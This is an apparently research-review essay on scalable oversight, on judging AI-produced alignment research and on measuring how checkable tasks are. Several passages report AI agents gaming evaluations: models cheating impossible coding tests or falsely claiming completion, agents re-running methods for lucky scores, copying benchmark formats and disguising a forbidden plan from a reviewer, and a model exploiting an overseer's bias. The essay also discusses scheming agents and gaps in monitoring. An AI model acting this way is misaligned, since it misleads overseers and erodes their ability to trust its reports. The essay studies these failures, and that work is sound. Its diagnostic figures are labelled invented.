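| Biased | Critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Critiques fully corrected for negligence, and training with the negligent overseer went exactly as it did with a flawless one that also received critiques. They did not correct for bias, because an overseer who misjudges how similar a word is will still misjudge it after a critic points to it. Even so, the incentive to cheat did less damage with critiques, though longer training might have produced a larger effect. The debate experiments showed the same difference between missing information and missing skill, but here the model also learns to exploit whichever weakness remains.

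Jiang and colleagues point out that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which does not always mean informing them.

Every clue has an exact score, so the experiment doesn't test unverifiable tasks, and the overseer's bias, halving a number, is simpler than any human bias. The experiment's most useful contribution is giving the model an incentive to cheat. With critiques, the biased overseer's model lost 0.2 points of true score under this pressure, while the score the overseer gave it went up. A sandwiching experiment without that pressure might not have revealed the weakness.

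### When the outputs are safety research

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same process in alignment research. Under the plan they examine, today's AI agents and human researchers jointly estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a goal. If the estimated probability is high enough, developers deploy those agents, which then help assess the generation after them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

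One argument is that it is difficult to judge how far evidence from safe tests carries over to a dangerous situation. Later experiments in physics exposed mistaken judgements such as the belief in the aether, but in alignment, according to this argument, a mistaken estimate may lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

Researchers can now predict from tests how the next model will behave, release it and see whether they were right, so the claim that such predictions can't be checked is too strong for current models. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch, because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning. But this feedback only covers failures that people notice and can recover from. The claim does hold for a system able to hide its goals or do irreparable harm, because predictions about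 its behaviour can't in practice be checked before deployment.

Training on flawed judgement makes errors harder to find. An agent rewarded for research that reviewers approve will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, as Wen's models did. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test under the name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

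Bowkis and colleagues' evidence from recent models is less direct. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents sometimes produce misleading work when honest work can't succeed. But somebody caught these cases, so they don't show that reviewers would miss them. Human researchers also write to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will be worse in this respect, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

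The usual remedy is to split the work into parts that a person can check, but some parts will still need judgement. For example, a person might have to judge how much an experiment on a model trained to misbehave reveals about a more capable model that was not. Methods such as debate assume that a person can answer each such question correctly. The TASTE researchers, who judged proposals for broadly similar experiments, agreed with a separate pair of people only about half the time.

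Splitting a question may not help even when each part is easier to judge than the whole, although Bowkis and colleagues say that it is still useful under that condition. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 judgements that must all be right, and a reviewer gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 will be right only about 36% of the time, so a reviewer who could judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time would do better not to split it. Debate avoids this problem because the judge rules only on the point that the two sides contest, but the result then depends on whether they contest the right one.

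The last step in the argument is to combine the evidence. Suppose assessors think a new model is equally likely to be scheming or honest, and ten studies each test which it is. An honest model always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

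Now suppose that all ten studies rest on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, a schemer passes every test. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is now a little over 10%, and the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Another thousand studies of the same kind would leave it at about 9%. The combined estimate can be badly overconfident even if no single study contains a mistake.

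The arithmetic is sound, but the shared assumption only causes trouble if the assessors don't know about it or underestimate it. If they do know, they can test the assumption or look for a study that doesn't rely on it, as medical statisticians did with the laboratory culture for melioidosis. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering, for mapping such connections, but they expect some to stay hidden because agents may share weights, training data and reward models. That expectation is reasonable, given that the votes of Kohli's nine AI judges were together worth about two independent votes. Assessors could rely on fewer studies to keep the connections manageable, but if an agent picks the studies, they have to trust its choice.

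### Automated researchers with benchmarks to aim at

Some alignment problems can already be measured without relying on a reviewer's opinion of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covers ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (flattery of the user's opinions), leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

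For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, and then tried again. Methods were judged mainly by how much of the gap they closed between the model's original score and a perfect one, averaged so that a method got no credit if any benchmark failed to improve. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

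According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. For every failure, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and usually reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. When agents aimed at only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

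Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

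Chen and colleagues say the comparison is lopsided. The agents saw their results and tried again, while the humans submitted an idea and never found out how it did. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, compared with about four human ideas. Even if people and agents had drawn their ideas from the same pool, the best of the 154 would come from the agents 97% of the time. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and six researchers closed 20%, but the agents' figure averages their final results, while the researchers' figure averages all their methods.

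A fairer test of human judgement compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. So on problems with a score to aim at, an experienced researcher's choice of starting point had no detectable benefit.

Chen and colleagues present their tasks as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", but this is only partly true. Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the open-ended audits. A method that exploited a blind spot in AI judges could score well on both those benchmarks and the audits. The hidden benchmarks make this less likely, especially those scored by a fixed rule.

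The check on general abilities was also coarse. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The scores still passed because the test samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents sometimes tried to improve the score without improving the model. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an existing method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the final review of its own work, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

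In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The winning data raised the early version's score in the alignment audits to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. This is closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a weaker AI was helping to align a stronger one. Deciding what the 65% means for behaviour outside the audit still requires judgement.

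The study shows that agents can do well once somebody has decided what to measure. It can't cover failures that have no benchmark. It also did not test for failures that appear only after days of work, or check whether the gains would survive heavy training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues list all of these as open problems and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

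An earlier project suggests some caution in assuming that benchmark results will carry over to real use. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents studied how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The Decoder reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human team, but that the results disappeared in production.

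### Irving and Yudkowsky on limited judges

Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, helped propose AI debate as a training method in 2018. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, which, according to 80,000 Hours, works on aligning superintelligence. In August 2026 he publicly discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of plans to build superhuman AI.

In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky and Irving start by naming beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raises or lowers a hand to show how much he disagrees. Yudkowsky first says that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

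Irving's disagreement can't rest on confidence in human judges, since he has argued in a paper that their judgement of alignment research is systematically flawed. That paper treats better oversight methods and predictable generalisation from easier tasks as unsolved but worth pursuing. Irving expects companies to depend on such methods. When the podcast host Tom Reed asked him how the leading laboratories will deal with misaligned superintelligence, he guessed that they would combine training in good character, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.

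Yudkowsky has argued that an AI able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust until alignment was solved. If so, a weak judge given an AI assistant would face the same problem in deciding whether to trust the assistant. The Codenames experiment shows one way around this, since the overseer could check each critique itself instead of trusting the critic. That was enough when the overseer's only fault was failing to look. The biased overseer could also check the critiques, but it judged them wrongly. If a safety assessment depends on how far an experiment's result applies to a more capable model, an assistant can point the reviewer to the experiment, but the reviewer still has to weigh it correctly.

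## Proposals for measuring how checkable a task is

More time, a critique or a better-trained reviewer will help with some tasks but not others, so developers would like to know how checkable a task is before choosing a remedy. Several people have listed properties that make a task verifiable, and researchers have begun to score tasks in bulk. Most of these measures estimate how easily an AI model could learn the task, which is slightly different from how checkable it is.

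### Two lists of conditions

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, sets out five conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
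- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has a shorter list, which Willison (2025) quotes. The task should be *resettable* (the AI can start a new attempt), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automated process can reward each one).

The table applies both lists to three tasks.

| | Coding problem with tests | Treatment recommendation | Research proposal |
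|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, if the tests capture what the user wants | Largely for survival, less so where patients weigh side effects differently | Partly, since researchers value rigour and novelty differently |
| Fast | Seconds | Weeks to years | About 100 hours of work in Si's experiment |
| Scalable | Yes | Only with many patients | Only with many researchers |
| Low noise | Yes, if the tests cover unusual cases | No, since patients can recover despite bad advice | No, since a good idea can fail through bad luck |
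| Continuous | Share of tests passed | Degree of recovery | Size of the result, if the proposals share a goal |
| Resettable | Yes | No, since nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point | Partly, since a team can start again but remembers what it learned |
| Efficient | Yes | No | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Only through a stand-in, such as a checklist | Only through a stand-in, such as an AI judge |

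The treatment recommendation does badly on both lists, yet it may well have a right answer, because one drug may save more lives than another. Conversely, a program that scores soup recipes by their salt content meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, since an AI can try a million recipes and get an instant score for each, but diners will still disagree about how salty the soup should be.

Only Wei's first condition concerns whether an answer exists, and it refers to agreement. Physicists in 1880 agreed about the aether and were wrong. Neither Wei nor Karpathy was trying to measure whether answers exist. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and Karpathy's conditions describe how far an AI can practise. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that, in a later talk, Karpathy expected AI to automate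 everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the task. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Keles objects that factoring large numbers is a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed set of prime factors by multiplying them, but a wrong answer doesn't show how close it was, so a model can't improve by comparing its failures. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). The previous record, for the 250-digit RSA-250, had stood since February 2020 (PrimePages, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026).

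The objection is stronger against Wei's prediction than against the five conditions, because factoring fails the fifth. Wei suggests getting around that condition by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. But if every attempt fails, the average is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

### Scores for occupations and for human choices

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a database of the work people do in each American occupation. An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decided whether a task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero. Otherwise the model rated it from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, including how reliably someone could verify the result and how cheaply a computer could simulate the setting. The index rescales the average rating:

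index = 100 × (average rating − 1) / 9

Data entry keyers scored highest on the index, at 76, while dishwashers were among 47 occupations that scored zero, even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The index measures how well a job suits training in software, as its creators intended, so it isn't a ranking of how checkable jobs are.

The verification rating comes closer to measuring how checkable a task is. It averaged 5.2 among the tasks that passed the physical test, the second lowest of the eight ratings. But a 10 means a program can check the work with certainty, and a 1 means checking it takes rare experts who disagree. A low rating could therefore reflect either a shortage of skilled judges or a question with several acceptable answers.

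Two other models gave similar scores, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations. Some of that agreement comes from the 44% of tasks that score zero because they are physical, since the models mostly agreed on which tasks those were. The agreement also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because none of the models tried to check any actual work.

Similar scores have varied more between models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study in which three models labelled tasks by how much time AI could save, and agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), models in a similar replication disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work. Those jobs depend heavily on judgement and unwritten know-how, so the scores may be least reliable for the tasks that are hardest to check.

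Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, started from people's decisions. They collected 2.8 million texts, with records of which ones editors had accepted, juries had honoured or readers had voted for, and built 42 prediction tasks from them. For each task they trained three predictors:

- One used only computer programs, such as a check that a code change breaks no tests.
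- One also used written criteria, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model scored.
- One read the whole text as well and learned from past decisions.

They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one they hadn't, so that guessing scores 0.5. The share of predictable preference that people can put into words is then:

articulable share = (score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the full predictor − 0.5)

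For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives a share of 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal AI judge of the criteria would raise their score by at most 0.031 on any task. That is less than a quarter of the 0.127 gap between the two scores for stories, so a weak AI judge can't explain most of it.

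The articulable share measures how fully people's reasons for a choice can be written down, not whether they chose correctly. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic checks of correctness scored 0.55 or less at predicting which answer the asker accepted. A proof can be fully checkable even if the asker preferred a clearer proof.

### Four quantities that researchers could estimate

Experiments on the task itself could measure more directly how checkable it is. The four below would each narrow down why an evaluation fails, but each can mislead.

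*Cost to check* is the time or money that a judge needs to reach a chosen accuracy, such as 95%. To estimate it, researchers would randomly assign judges different time limits on questions with known answers and plot accuracy against time. If judges reach 80% in one hour and 95% in four, the task takes four hours to check at 95% accuracy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a whole economy with a related measure, the share of tasks on which an expert can establish the truth within a given budget and an acceptable delay. Delay needs its own limit because money can't always shorten it. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds but would take years to test.

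Estimating the effort needed to check an answer requires an answer key, so the estimate leaves out questions that nobody has managed to check, which may take the most effort. The estimate also depends on what information the judge has. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes *auxiliary information*, which someone could produce from the problem and the solution alone, from *privileged information*, such as an answer key, which nobody knows how to produce that way. A critique of a proof is auxiliary. It saves the judge work but contains nothing that a judge with unlimited resources couldn't have worked out. Privileged information can make possible a check that nobody could otherwise carry out. If a check takes two minutes with the answer key, we therefore can't infer much about how much effort it would take without the key.

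The *gain from expertise* is the rise in accuracy for each added unit of skill:

gain = (accuracy of stronger judges − accuracy of weaker judges) / difference in skill

Researchers would need to have weaker and stronger judges evaluate the same outputs in the same amount of time, and to test the judges' skill separately. Years of training are a poor measure of skill, because the first year may teach most of what matters. If the stronger judges score much higher, that is good evidence that the weaker judges were making mistakes, unless the stronger judges' colleagues wrote the answer key and share their opinions. Equal scores are harder to interpret. The question may be a matter of taste, or so easy that everyone gets it right, like spotting a bus. The stronger judges may also have the wrong kind of skill, as when a cardiologist looks for a bug in a program.

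The *share of disagreements left after discussion* is the number of unresolved cases divided by the number of initial disagreements. It was 37% for the sleep technologists. Measuring it requires private answers from before and after the discussion, and a separate group for comparison. Social pressure makes the share too low, while a discussion without time to reply makes it too high. Baig and colleagues chose their final 92 pairs for likely agreement, so these can't show how often researchers disagree about proposals in general. A high share also doesn't show whether the judges are weak or the task is unverifiable.

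Researchers could estimate the *share of items with more than one acceptable answer* from response sets, in which raters mark every answer they would accept. They could count the items on which at least half of careful raters accept two or more. The count will be too high if raters mark both answers when they are unsure, so they need a separate option for "can't tell". It can also be too low. If each of the six diners insists that only their own preference is right, nobody marks two answers, and the soup appears to have a single right answer that half of them missed. Asking raters whether the other answer is wrong or just not their choice would expose some of these cases.

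### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can check today can be checked later. Researchers can ask judges for forecasts, such as the probability that a new AI model will fail a certain safety test by June, and score them once the result is known. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A single miss doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five, so researchers need many forecasts. They also need to define in advance what counts as the event.

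To avoid the wait, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenter knows the result but it isn't in the training data. They propose giving an AI agent the notes and code from a completed project and judging how well it continues the work against what the human researchers did. Another idea is to have people from outside the field solve such problems with agents' help, and to vary how the teams work and review each other. More finished research is available for testing older models because their cut-off dates are earlier, but results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones.

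These tests must hide the result from both the human judges and the agent, which could look it up if it has web access. Finished projects are also an unrepresentative sample, because researchers abandon many that go badly. When the test works, it shows that a question had an answer and which judges missed it. But a question that stays open may have no determinate answer or may just be slow to resolve.

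A delayed outcome is useful only if it measures the right thing. *TastyBench* tested whether AI models have research taste, the judgement that helps a researcher choose good projects, and used the speed at which a paper gains citations as the outcome. It collected papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, kept 38 that fitted the topic and had at least 20 citations, and ranked them by citations per month over 15 months. AI models then read a description of each paper's idea, without results, and chose between two projects at a time. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a ranking and correlated it with the citation ranking.

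Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did about equally badly, even when the prompt told them to care only about citations. Longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The creators took 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and concluded that the models fell short of it.

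That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The creators say that citations may reflect the authors' prestige or access to computing power, that they included only successful published work, and that they had no human scores for comparison. If prestige drives citations, a perfect judge of ideas would score badly too. A low score could mean that the models are weak judges, that nobody could predict the citations from the idea alone, or that citations are a poor measure of a project's value. A high score would also have been ambiguous, because the papers appeared before the models' training data ended and a model might have remembered which ones became famous.

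Other outcomes might have favoured different judges. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that predict a paper's citations agree only weakly with those that predict prizes (rank correlation 0.47). One reader of *TastyBench* proposed asking models to suggest research topics as of their cut-off date and comparing the suggestions with what the field published next. The creators found this interesting but pointed out that it treats actual trends as the ground truth, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

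### A diagnostic sequence

A series of measurements can help narrow down whether evaluations fail because the judges are weak or because the task is unverifiable, though no single one can settle it. Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of AI-written research plans and asks two researchers which plan in each pair is better. They disagree on 300 pairs. The company runs the cheapest tests on those pairs first, then runs each later test only on the disagreements that are still unexplained.

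| Test | Invented result | What the result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat ratings on all 300 pairs, weeks later | At least one researcher switches on 60 pairs, and both repeat their choice on 240 | Two firm, opposing opinions on the 60, and passing slips on most of the 240 | Carelessness or indifference on the 60, and lasting mistakes or tastes on the 240 |
| Response sets on all 300 | On 50 pairs, both researchers say that either plan would do | A real dispute about those 50 | A flaw that both researchers overlooked |
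| Written discussion of the other 250 | On 100 pairs, one researcher changes sides over a detail they had missed, and a separate pair of researchers reaches the same verdict on 90 of these | Taste as the main cause, and victory for whoever argued harder | A mistake that both pairs of researchers share |
| Two specialists with a full day for each of the other 150 | On 60 pairs, they independently name the same serious flaw in the same plan | A question with no answer, or one too costly to check | Anything on the other 90 |
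| Carrying out both plans in 30 of the other 90, chosen at random | In 12 pairs, one plan works clearly better, and does so again when repeated | Two equally good plans in those 12 | Equal plans, or too small a difference to detect, in the other 18 |

The repeat ratings are more informative when combined with the response sets. Suppose 35 of the 60 pairs on which somebody switched are among the 50 where either plan would do. Then most of the inconsistency came from indifference, and training the researchers to be more careful would have achieved little.

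Weak judging explains 160 of the 300 disagreements, the 100 that discussion settled and the 60 that the specialists settled. Another 50 are probably indeterminate. If the sample of 30 is typical, about 36 of the other 90, give or take a dozen, have an answer that could be found only by carrying out the plans. Checking each of these would take 200 hours, 100 for each of the two plans. Whether they count as uncheckable in practice depends on whether the company would spend that much time. The remaining 54 are unexplained, and the company would need more runs or a more precise definition of success to make progress on them.

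If the company had stopped after discussion and dismissed the 150 remaining disagreements as matters of taste, it would have been wrong about roughly 96 of them.

The 700 pairs on which the researchers agreed also need checking, since two people can make the same mistake. Suppose the specialists examine a random 100 of these pairs and find that the researchers chose the worse plan in six. That suggests the researchers were wrong on about 42 of the 700, and neither repeat ratings nor discussion would have revealed those errors.

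### When the judge can't see the difference

The specialists may also be too weak for the task, and a clean result doesn't show whether they are. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains why mathematically, describing each judge by a *partition* that sorts everything the judge might see into groups of things the judge can't tell apart. A judge has to give the same verdict on everything in a group. If two plans differ only in a flaw that the judge can't perceive, the judge will accept both or reject both, and will be wrong about one.

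Suppose a judge who can't tell red from green holds up red, green and blue cards and asks people to hand back a card of the same colour. Ana sees all three colours. Ben, like the judge, can't tell red from green. Cara sees red clearly but can't tell green from blue. She has to respond to green and blue in the same way, so she will fail on one of them. Ana can pass, and so can Ben, because the judge sees a match even if he answers a green card with a red one.

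Mahran proves a general version of this result. If the judge tries every case, a pass shows that a person or model makes every distinction the judge makes. It doesn't show whether they make finer ones, or whether the judge's distinctions were fine enough for the task. If the job is to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, Ben can't do it, but his record is the same as Ana's.

Adding a judge helps only if the new judge can tell apart two things that none of the others can. A thousand judges with Ben's eyesight can't tell apart any more colours than one can, and having a single AI judge vote a thousand times doesn't help either. But judges like Ben and Cara can together distinguish all three colours, because each sees the difference that the other misses.

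The theory sets limits on what a judge can certify, but it doesn't show how often real judges fall short of those limits. A judge may also notice that two plans differ and still prefer the worse one.

In the invented dataset, the specialists found nothing wrong with 94 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Those verdicts may be right, or the specialists may share the researchers' blind spot. Asking the specialists how confident they are won't settle which, because their confidence depends on the same limited ability to see flaws. The company could plant pairs of plans that differ only in a known flaw and see whether the specialists judge them differently, but someone who can already see that flaw would have to write them.
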